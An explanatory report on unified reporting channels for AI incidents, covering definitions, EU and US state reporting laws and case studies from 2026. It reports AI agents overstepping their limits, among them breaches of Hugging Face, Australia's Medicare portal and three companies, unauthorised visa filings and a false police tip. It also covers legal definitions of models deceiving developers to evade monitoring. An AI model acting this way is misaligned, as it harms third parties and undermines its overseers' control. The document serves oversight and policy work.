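# Unified Reporting Channels for AI Incidents

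## What is an AI incident report, and what would a unified channel merge?

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, or broke the limits its operator had set. Some reports go to government agencies because the law requires it. Others go to the company behind a chatbot, or to a public database that anyone can add to. Engineers use the reports to find and fix faults, and regulators use them to see which failures recur and who should be held responsible. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have relied on incident reports for decades. In AI the practice is recent, and lawmakers and companies have created reporting channels separately, one at a time.

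One failure can therefore trigger several reporting duties at once. Suppose a company develops one of the most powerful AI models and sells an agent built on it (a program that carries out tasks on its own) in the United States and Europe. The agent breaks into a hospital's network, and patients die. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), California gives a developer 15 days to report such an event, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois, whose laws take effect at the start of 2027, allow 72 hours, and the EU requires the company to notify its AI Office "without undue delay". If the event also compromised the agent's own security as a software product, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies too. It requires a warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that, according to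 *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA). The company would then have to report the same event under five laws, on four timetables, with no common form.

Reports of other events have no obvious recipient. When OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. A clearly marked reporting address might have helped OpenAI direct the email, but it would not have shortened the delay.

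Merging the channels is a common proposal for both problems. "Merging" can mean anything from a web page listing addresses to a new agency, and whether it brings in more reports depends on where reports now get lost.

### What counts as an incident

The harm half of the definition above follows the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) lists the harms that count: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal protections such as labour rights and copyright, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It includes indirect harm, harm from misuse and financial loss, so even a very small harm can qualify. For example, an agent caused an AI incident when it bought eggs after its user had asked it only to check prices, a case described in Bloomberg Government's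 *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*.

A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. For example, an AI agent under test tries to reach a live payment system and a network filter blocks it. Specialists disagree about whether to count near misses as incidents. Perset and Aranda class them as hazards instead. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of reporting in nine safety-critical American industries, classes them as incidents. The choice greatly affects the totals. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI events followed a similar pattern, two portals that classed near misses differently could receive the same reports and publish counts that differed fivefold.

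A serious incident is one that meets a law's threshold for mandatory reporting, which varies by law. Perset and Aranda's definition, which they aligned with the one then proposed for the EU's AI Act, covers death, serious harm to health, and comparably grave harm in other categories. Disruption to infrastructure, for example, must be both serious and irreversible. If a diagnostic tool missed a stroke and the patient died untreated as a result, the incident would qualify.

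The newest term is "control incident". It comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA). "Super intelligence" is the administration's word for advanced AI. A control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator imposed. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) gives an example. Anthropic told a model under test to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete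 visa applications there across May and August. The department processed none of them. If an attacker had planted an instruction that sent the model to the live site, the agencies would have treated the action as instructed, and it would not have made the event a control incident.

A cyber incident targets a computer system or its information, whereas a control incident originates from an AI system. An agent that breaks into another firm's server causes both, but one that makes an unauthorised bank transfer may cause only a control incident. A government that added AI events to an existing cyber portal would therefore need to add questions about the agent, its instructions and its operator, and to tell people that the portal also covers events in which nobody was hacked.

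### Who reports, and under what rule

Five parties may each know a different part of the same event. The developer that trained the model may hold records from many customers. The organisation that deployed it, perhaps a bank or a hospital, knows what happened on its own premises. An employee of either may know what managers would rather keep quiet. The user knows what was said in the conversation. A bystander, who never chose to deal with an AI system, may know only about the damage. Philadelphia's police department was such a bystander when another Anthropic model under test sent it a false tip.

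Experience outside AI suggests that reports from one group are not enough. Wei and Heim describe the US aviation regulator's records of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, which by one estimate capture 91% of them. Most reports arrive through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of the reports and add detail to another 7% that someone else filed. Consumers complain to whoever is closest. In a European Commission poll about faulty products, 81% of those with a problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A public portal for AI users would have to overcome that habit or collect the complaints that companies already receive.

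Some AI systems have no developer monitoring them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that freely available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers cannot report what downloaded copies of their models do on other people's computers, which is one reason Matias and Zhang want independent reporting alongside the duties on leading developers. After a workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters still to clarify.

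Reports also differ in what prompts them. Mandatory reports are required by law, usually from companies and for serious events. Voluntary reports cover what the law doesn't require, especially near misses. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, describes a case in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, where they tried to break into the database and impersonated staff. Both organisations published accounts, though no regulator had required them to. Whistleblower reports come from insiders who disclose danger or wrongdoing, often against their employer's wishes, and who need legal protection from reprisal. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, instead divide reporting into mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and call for all three.

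These reporters want different things from a channel. A company's lawyer wants a dated receipt to prove that the company met its deadline, while a frightened employee may not want their name recorded.

### Five degrees of unification

Proposals for a unified channel range over five degrees, each of which spares the reporter a different chore.

| Degree | For the reporter | For the authority |
|---|---|---|
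| Information point: a website that tells people where and how to report, but receives no reports | Less searching; just as many forms and filings | Fewer misdirected reports; no new data |
| Common form: every recipient asks the same questions | One account to write, still several to send | Reports that it can compare and exchange; less freedom to ask its own questions |
| Single entry point: one place to file, which passes the report to every authority entitled to it | One filing; the duties under each law remain | Dependence on someone else's routing |
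| Central database: all reports end up in one store | Little visible change, but possibly more readers | A view across sectors and a way to match duplicates; disputes over access and security |
| Single responsible authority: one body receives, assesses and acts | One reader and one set of follow-up questions | A clear duty to respond for one body; a loss of power for the rest |

The OECD has drafted a common reporting form. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, gathered 88 possible criteria from four sources, including a public incident database and a portal for product recalls. They kept the criteria that appeared in at least three of the sources, along with a few others that supplied essential detail. The resulting form has 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory. Countries can decide for themselves how to use the answers.

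Single entry points already operate outside AI, but they merge different things. The EU's platform for the Cyber Resilience Act, which opened in September 2026, merges recipients under one law, as Markovic reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). A manufacturer files one report, which goes to its national CSIRT (the computer security incident response team that receives cyber reports and helps victims), to the CSIRTs of other countries where the product is on sale, and to ENISA. The manufacturer must still work out which country's CSIRT comes first, generally from the location of its main establishment. The National Response Center, which the US Coast Guard runs, merges subjects. Wei and Heim describe how it takes reports of environmental damage, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each to the agency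 responsible. An AI portal would probably have to merge both recipients and subjects, since an AI failure can be a data breach, a medical injury and a case of discrimination, in several countries at once.

A government can adopt these degrees in any order. The aviation regulator's wildlife records are kept in a central database that takes reports through many channels, and a routing desk can work without a shared archive. A government may also want a central database for its own use. In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued that the UK's technology ministry lacked a central, current picture of AI incidents and risked learning of new harms from the news. A database could give officials that picture, but it doesn't help a reporter faced with three forms unless someone also merges the forms.

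### The chain from event to report

A reportable event becomes a report only if someone notices it, recognises it as reportable, is willing to report it, and completes the form.

An AI incident can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026; by Hoefer's account, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October. Anthropic could not have reported the incident through any portal in August, because it did not yet know about it. Matias and Zhang add that after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in the summer of 2026, other developers soon looked for and found similar incidents of their own that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

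Recognizing a reportable incident can be difficult. In that summer's breakout, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, California officials said that the event fell below the state's threshold. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but specialists disagree about whether EU law required it to. Fischer and Presta call this unclear, since the breach killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the event reportable but warns that future ones may not be. If specialists disagree about one of the best-documented cases of the year, a hospital administrator with a malfunctioning chatbot has little basis for deciding whether to report it.

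Willingness to report depends on what the reporter stands to lose. Wei and Heim find that fear of identification, and of the reprisals that may follow, is a primary reason individuals stay silent, and that this fear persists even when reporting is anonymous. Companies have a similar fear. Hoefer observes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, all of which would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor.

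A merger most directly eases the last step, completing the form. A witness may abandon a long form halfway, not know the model version needed for a required field, or give up after the second of three portals.

Because each step works only on what the previous one let through, the rates multiply:

reports = events × share noticed × share recognised × share volunteered × share filed

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 reportable events occur. People notice 50% of them (500), recognise 40% of those as reportable (200), are willing to report 50% of those (100), and file reports for 70% of those. The authority receives 70 reports, so the under-reporting rate, the share of reportable events for which nobody filed a report, is 93%. If the form were perfect and every willing reporter finished it, the authority would receive 100 reports. If the form stayed the same but recognition doubled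 from 40% to 80%, it would receive 140. Raising recognition from 40% to about 57% would have the same effect as the perfect form.

Portals may still be a good investment despite this arithmetic, because they may change more than the form. Clear guidance on a portal's first page may help people recognise a reportable event. The choice of who reads the reports may also raise or lower willingness to submit them. If the form were perfect but people feared the reader, and willingness fell from 50% to 35%, the authority would again receive 70 reports.

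The calculation also assumes one potential reporter for each event. If every event instead had two witnesses who acted independently, each with the same 7% chance of filing, the authority would learn of about 135 of the 1,000 events. It would receive 140 reports, including about five duplicates to sort out. Adding potential reporters can thus increase the number of events reported nearly as much as doubling recognition. None of these figures measures completeness, the share of the information needed for assessment that a report contains. A shorter form could bring in more reports with less information in each.

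AI channels are too new to show how a merger affects any of these rates, so the nearest evidence comes from drug safety and cyber security. Drug safety researchers have long studied which reactions doctors leave unreported, and Europe moved its reports into one database. In cyber security, companies face similar deadlines, overlapping authorities and the same fear of liability. One-stop government portals show only whether people use a single entry point once a government has built it.

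## Who must report AI incidents today, and to whom?

Most people who see an AI system fail have no legal duty to report it. As of December 2026, the reporting laws written for AI apply mainly to companies that develop the most powerful models. The EU and California have such laws in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU has also enacted a broader duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or read medical scans, but has postponed its start. The US federal government has no general reporting law for AI and relies on voluntary reports.

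The EU requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, to report incidents. The American state laws instead require reports from "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | Provider of a high-risk system | Serious incident | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened | Depends on national law |
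| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
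| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developer | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal practices | Organisations training or testing highly capable agents | Control incident or near miss | Voluntary | NIST, NSA and CISA | None |

### Europe's two duties

Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused a serious incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than the deadlines in the table. It may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. A deployer, such as an employer or hospital, that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

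Providers have nothing to report under Article 73 yet. The article is outside the chapter that the EU has postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in that chapter. The chapter was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that the EU adopted in June moved it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

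The same amendments may also change who receives the reports. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), they clarify when the AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises a system whose provider also developed the underlying model. National authorities still supervise some areas, including policing, border management and finance. A developer that sells its own chatbot across Europe could therefore have a single supervisor, the AI Office, while a bank using that chatbot would still answer to a national authority.

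Article 55 is already in force and covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be subject to the European duty but not to any of the three state laws.

The Act does not define "undue delay" in days, but a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines. Developers that sign it agree to report disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model, within five. They have ten days to report a death and 15 to report serious injury, violations of fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Meta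 declined to sign in 2025. Companies that have not signed must still report without undue delay, but they have more room to argue about how soon that is.

The code also helps its signatories determine whether they must report a breach that hurts nobody. Fischer and Presta note that Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding. They also report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's notification about the Hugging Face breach insufficient and opened an investigation. The first test of Article 55 may therefore concern a report's content as well as its timing.

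### Three states with one set of questions

Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, after California and New York, according to National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
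- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke the deception don't count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control. New York uses the same definition, and the National Law Review's summary of California's definition closely matches it.

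Under these thresholds, none of the three states would require a report if an agent stole $900 million from a bank without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer. Near misses are also exempt, except in some cases of deception. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

The states differ more on when the deadline starts. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, according to the law's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. If engineers find strong evidence of an incident on a Monday and the company's lawyers confirm it that Friday, the Illinois deadline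 would be Thursday, but the company could argue that New York's was the following Monday.

If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A New York developer that has alerted the police must still report to the new state office within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

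All three states ask for the same information: the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain-language description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer could therefore write one account and send it to all four recipients. Since the states already have a common form in practice, a shared portal would reduce the number of submissions by three per incident but would hardly reduce the writing.

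The three laws also allow a developer to comply by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, once the state has recognised it. New York would still require a copy of every report, and Illinois would require the federal standard to include independent audits. Congress has passed no such standard, but the laws also accept federal guidance documents, so a state could in principle recognise voluntary guidance if it were strict enough.

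The fines are modest for companies of this size. A smaller company that trained a frontier model would also have to report, but it would risk no fine under these laws if it didn't. According to the law firm O'Melveny, California's penalties cover only large frontier developers. New York and Illinois also fine only large developers for failing to report, and they define "large" as having annual revenue above $500 million.

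Members of the public can use the state portals too. California's is already open and takes confidential reports from developers and the public. Its link is on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, where a person harmed by a chatbot may not think to look first. The agencies must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. All three states exempt the reports from public records laws and plan to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

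### The federal government's request

No US federal statute imposes a general duty to report AI incidents, though older laws cover some of them. The manufacturer of an AI diagnostic tool, for example, must tell the Food and Drug Administration if the tool may have contributed to a death or serious injury.

Federal policy first focused on responding to incidents. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a presentation from May 2026, set out the government's plan to add AI to existing incident response procedures to minimize disruption to essential services when a system fails. Reporting became more urgent in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions during testing. According to Hoefer, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy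 any harm. It then asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to work out how laboratories should make these reports. No general statute requires these reports, although a company that wants government contracts or goodwill may still comply.

The following day, NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary guidance. Three of its ten practices concern reporting to affected parties, the government and the public. Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for reporting both control incidents and near misses to the three agencies. It defines a near miss more narrowly than everyday usage does, as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. An agent that tries and fails to get through a network boundary could qualify, but a badly written instruction that an agent happened to ignore might not.

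The agencies also recommend that developers create channels for outsiders to report control incidents to them. These could help developers learn of incidents they have not noticed. For example, a police force that received a false tip from an AI agent could alert the agent's developer if it could identify where the tip came from.

The voluntary federal channels cover far more than the compulsory state ones. For example, the visa applications that Anthropic's model filed injured nobody and fell far below the states' thresholds. Developers therefore have the most discretion over whether to report failures that caused no serious harm, which are the ones others could learn from with the least damage done.

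A laboratory could have two federal reporting routes, one for incidents in general and another for control incidents, unless Michael's process absorbs the agencies' channels. Hoefer says the task force is interested in a broader range of incidents than the agencies are, including hacks and jailbreaks (in which a user tricks a model into breaking its rules).

### One hospital, several clocks

Suppose a hospital in an EU country uses AI software to read brain scans. The software misses a bleed, and the patient suffers permanent damage. Staff investigating the error find that the software has also copied thousands of patient records to a folder that anyone on the internet can open. They discover both problems at 9 a.m. on a Monday and tell the manufacturer at once.

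| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive | Hospital | The leak, if it counts as a significant incident | Warning by 9 a.m. Tuesday; notification by 9 a.m. Thursday; final report a month later | National CSIRT or cyber authority |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | Hospital | The leak of personal data | 9 a.m. Thursday, where feasible | Data protection authority |
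| GDPR | Hospital | The leak, if it puts patients at high risk | Without undue delay | The patients |
| Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | The injury | 10 days if the harm was unanticipated, otherwise 15 | National medical device authority |
| AI Act, Article 73 (from August 2028) | Manufacturer | Only a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | Authority chosen by the country |
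| AI Act, Article 26 (from August 2028) | Hospital | Any serious incident | Immediately | Manufacturer first, then importer or distributor and market surveillance authority |

Three of these laws apply today. The hospital would make at least four filings to two authorities, counting the cyber warning, notification and final report separately. It would probably also have to write to the patients. The manufacturer would report to a third authority. If the software ran on a third company's general-purpose model, that company might also have to notify the AI Office under Article 55. The Cyber Resilience Act would not require any further reports, because it exempts medical devices.

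Article 73 of the AI Act spares the manufacturer from having to report the injury both as a device failure and, from 2028, as an AI incident. The manufacturer must file an AI report only for breaches of the rules that protect fundamental rights. Each country chooses who receives these reports, and if it chooses its medical device authority, the manufacturer would have a single recipient. Providers of some other high-risk systems get similar relief if another EU law already requires equivalent reports from them.

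The relief is incomplete. Data protection is itself a fundamental right in the EU, so the manufacturer might still have to file an AI report about the leak, in addition to the hospital's notification under the GDPR. Article 26, which covers deployers, has no matching exemption, so the hospital might have to report the injury to the market surveillance authority even though the manufacturer does not. The June amendments might remedy this. EUbusiness explains that the Commission can now limit the AI Act's application where laws on products such as medical devices, toys and lifts already contain similar requirements for AI.

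A portal that merged only AI reports would save this hospital's staff no work today, because none of the three laws that now apply treats the event as an AI incident. To help, it would have to merge cybersecurity and data protection reports, but European governments have resisted a shared entry point even for cyber incidents.

### Workers inside AI companies

Employees have separate channels. In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, opened a confidential portal where AI workers can report unsafe conduct, according to Laguerre's *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports Now Available* (2026). Companies will instead report to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. Separate channels may be useful because workers may not want to use the same one as their company's lawyers. But the RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, and workers who fear reprisals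 must rely on the state's general employment law.

The AI laws in California and Illinois include their own protections for some workers. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, California's law protects certain whistleblowers and requires some companies to set up anonymous channels, but leaves out most people who work at AI companies. Illinois's law gives its most detailed protections to employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents, who can also use the attorney general's workplace hotline. It goes further than California's by amending the state's general whistleblower law to protect any employee who reports a violation of the AI law in good faith. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

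### People without a clear channel

Ordinary users have the fewest options. If an AI agent deletes an Ohio shop owner's accounts, the owner can complain to the company that sold the agent, but none of the state AI portals is designed for such a case, and the federal practices are mainly for developers. A user in California can report the same event through the state's portal, but it is unlikely to be a critical safety incident, and officials do not have to review the report. In the EU, anyone who believes that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, but many people who see an AI system do harm cannot point to a rule that was broken.

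Small organisations that deploy AI are in a similar position. In Europe, if an accounting firm's AI agent emailed tax returns to the wrong clients, the firm might have to report a data breach. If the agent miscalculated the returns, the firm would generally have no incident to report under the AI Act, because tax preparation software is not ordinarily high-risk. NIS2 exempts most companies with fewer than 50 employees. In the United States, the federal practices "may also apply to deployers", but a small firm has little reason to know they exist.

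People who run open models, which anyone can download, fall almost entirely outside the American rules. Someone who runs a copy isn't a frontier developer, and neither is someone who builds an agent on a smaller model, however capable the agent is. In a memo on New York's law, Matias and Zhang argue that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents. They note that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. They propose judging risk by how independently a system acts, where it operates and which tools it can use. They also propose collecting reports from everyone in the chain between developer and user.

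The proposal would extend reporting to the people who see these failures, but a duty on them would be hard to enforce, since no authority knows who is running a downloaded model. Matias and Zhang also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. For people running open models, an easy voluntary channel may be the only realistic option. It would need a much lower reporting threshold than the state portals, and staff assigned to read the reports.

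## What AI incidents have been reported so far, and by what route?

According to GovAI, the public learned of the AI breakouts of 2026 from developers, breached companies, independent researchers and government evaluators. None of the breakouts first became public through a legal reporting channel. Four incidents from the summer of 2026 show how the news reached the public and where it was delayed.

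| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who heard, and when | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face | July | July | The public in July; the EU by mid-September | Recognising it as reportable |
| An OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | The responsible agency on 10 September | Noticing, then willingness |
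| Google's Gemini breached three companies | During an outside lab's test | Unclear | The public, nearly two months later | Willingness |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | The police on 7 October | Noticing |

### Hugging Face and the question of an investigation

OpenAI was fairly open about the Hugging Face breach. It disclosed the breach in the month it happened, published a technical report, allowed an outside investigation and notified the EU. The problem was whether the breach legally counted as a reportable incident. It fell below California's threshold, and it may fall outside the EU's AI Act because OpenAI was testing the agents at the time and the Act exempts research.

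Accounts of what the EU did next conflict. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU in October as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had gained access to three outside organisations. Fischer and Presta later wrote that the AI Office had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. But on 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson as telling Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

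A single portal would have helped OpenAI little here, since the company already knew whom to tell in Brussels. The portal could have forwarded the same report to California, but officials there would still have considered the event below their threshold.

The AI Office sent its requests because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. If a standard form had covered these issues from the start, the AI Office might not have had to ask about them in October.

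### Medicare: 84 days, then nine more

The Medicare breach left the most detailed record, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to build a timeline. An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, entered the portal early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States). It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says the agent took no records about individual patients.

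OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, about 55 days later. It found the activity only because the Hugging Face breach had prompted a review of old training and evaluation runs. Another 29 days passed before it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September.

The email went to an address that Services Australia had set up for cybersecurity tips from the public. This was a reasonable place to report a vulnerability, but staff checked it only once a day. They opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, although the agency also had a 24-hour security operations centre. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence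 agency, that day. It did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

A staffed single entry point with good routing could have removed most of those nine days and reduced the number of notices. OpenAI's models had accessed the websites of three other public bodies that June. According to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI told Services Australia and Victoria's health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September. With one filing, all four might have heard on 10 September, if OpenAI had already worked out which sites were involved.

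The portal would not have shortened the 84 days before the email. OpenAI did not know about the breach for about the first 55 days, and it held the news back for the next 29 because it wanted to give agencies a complete account. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that it should have handled its response better and shared preliminary findings sooner. A rule that requires a short first notice, with details to follow, would address that second delay. Such a rule could apply whether reports go to one portal or four separate inboxes.

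Early notices may be wrong. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. In an article written after the apology almost three weeks later, Stanciuc says that the model stole login credentials from the Medicare portal. Either OpenAI learned more in the meantime or one of these accounts is mistaken. A reporting system that accepts early notices therefore needs a way to attach corrections to the original report, so that it doesn't count a second email to a different official as a second incident.

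In response to the breach, the Australian government also set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI promised a separate taskforce of local experts who do not work for the company. By the end of 2026, that taskforce is due to propose better rules for reporting such cases.

### The Gemini intrusions: two organisations that could have reported

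Google's Gemini broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. There is no general federal duty to report such incidents, so Google had little legal reason to disclose this one before it was asked, and it had some commercial reason not to.

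A voluntary reporting portal would probably not have changed Google's decision. It might have mattered more to the laboratory, which also saw the test and had less of its own reputation at stake. Evaluators do sometimes report on the models they test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published an incident report about an agent's unsanctioned behaviour while the institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A private laboratory may find this harder, because it depends on developers for access and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. To receive reports from such laboratories, a portal would have to accept them from evaluators as well as developers, and the law would have to override any contract that forbade reporting.

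### Philadelphia: a false tip in the spam folder

The Philadelphia incident did the least harm of the four. Anthropic had told a Claude model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was the police department's page on unsolved murders, where the model used the tip form to report seeing someone who matched a description. The department's system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

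The spam filter prevented harm, but it also left nobody at the department with a reason to complain. Only Anthropic could discover what had happened, and it took 72 days to do so. It told the police nine days later. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

A single portal could have saved at most those nine days. It would have been more useful for the wider group of incidents that Anthropic disclosed at the same time. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) says that some of these involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. One filing could have replaced those notices if the portal had routed it correctly, but that would have required contacts at every level of government, down to a city police department.

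These notices led the White House to demand that developers disclose incidents, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). A routine filing might not have had that effect. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, so a portal that sorted reports by severity might have ranked them near the bottom.

It is also uncertain whether the tip counts as a control incident under the federal definition. Anthropic's instructions, as ABC News reported them, barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but did not ban submitting forms in general. A lawyer could argue that the tip doesn't count because the model broke no control that Anthropic had set.

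### Why developers took so long to notice

Only the Medicare and Philadelphia incidents have full dates. Their combined time from event to notice was 165 days, and for about 127 of those the developer did not know what its model had done. A faster portal could have affected only the other 38 days.

Anthropic's search for earlier breaches shows why they are difficult to notice. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, using an automated first pass to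 select 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. The wider search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

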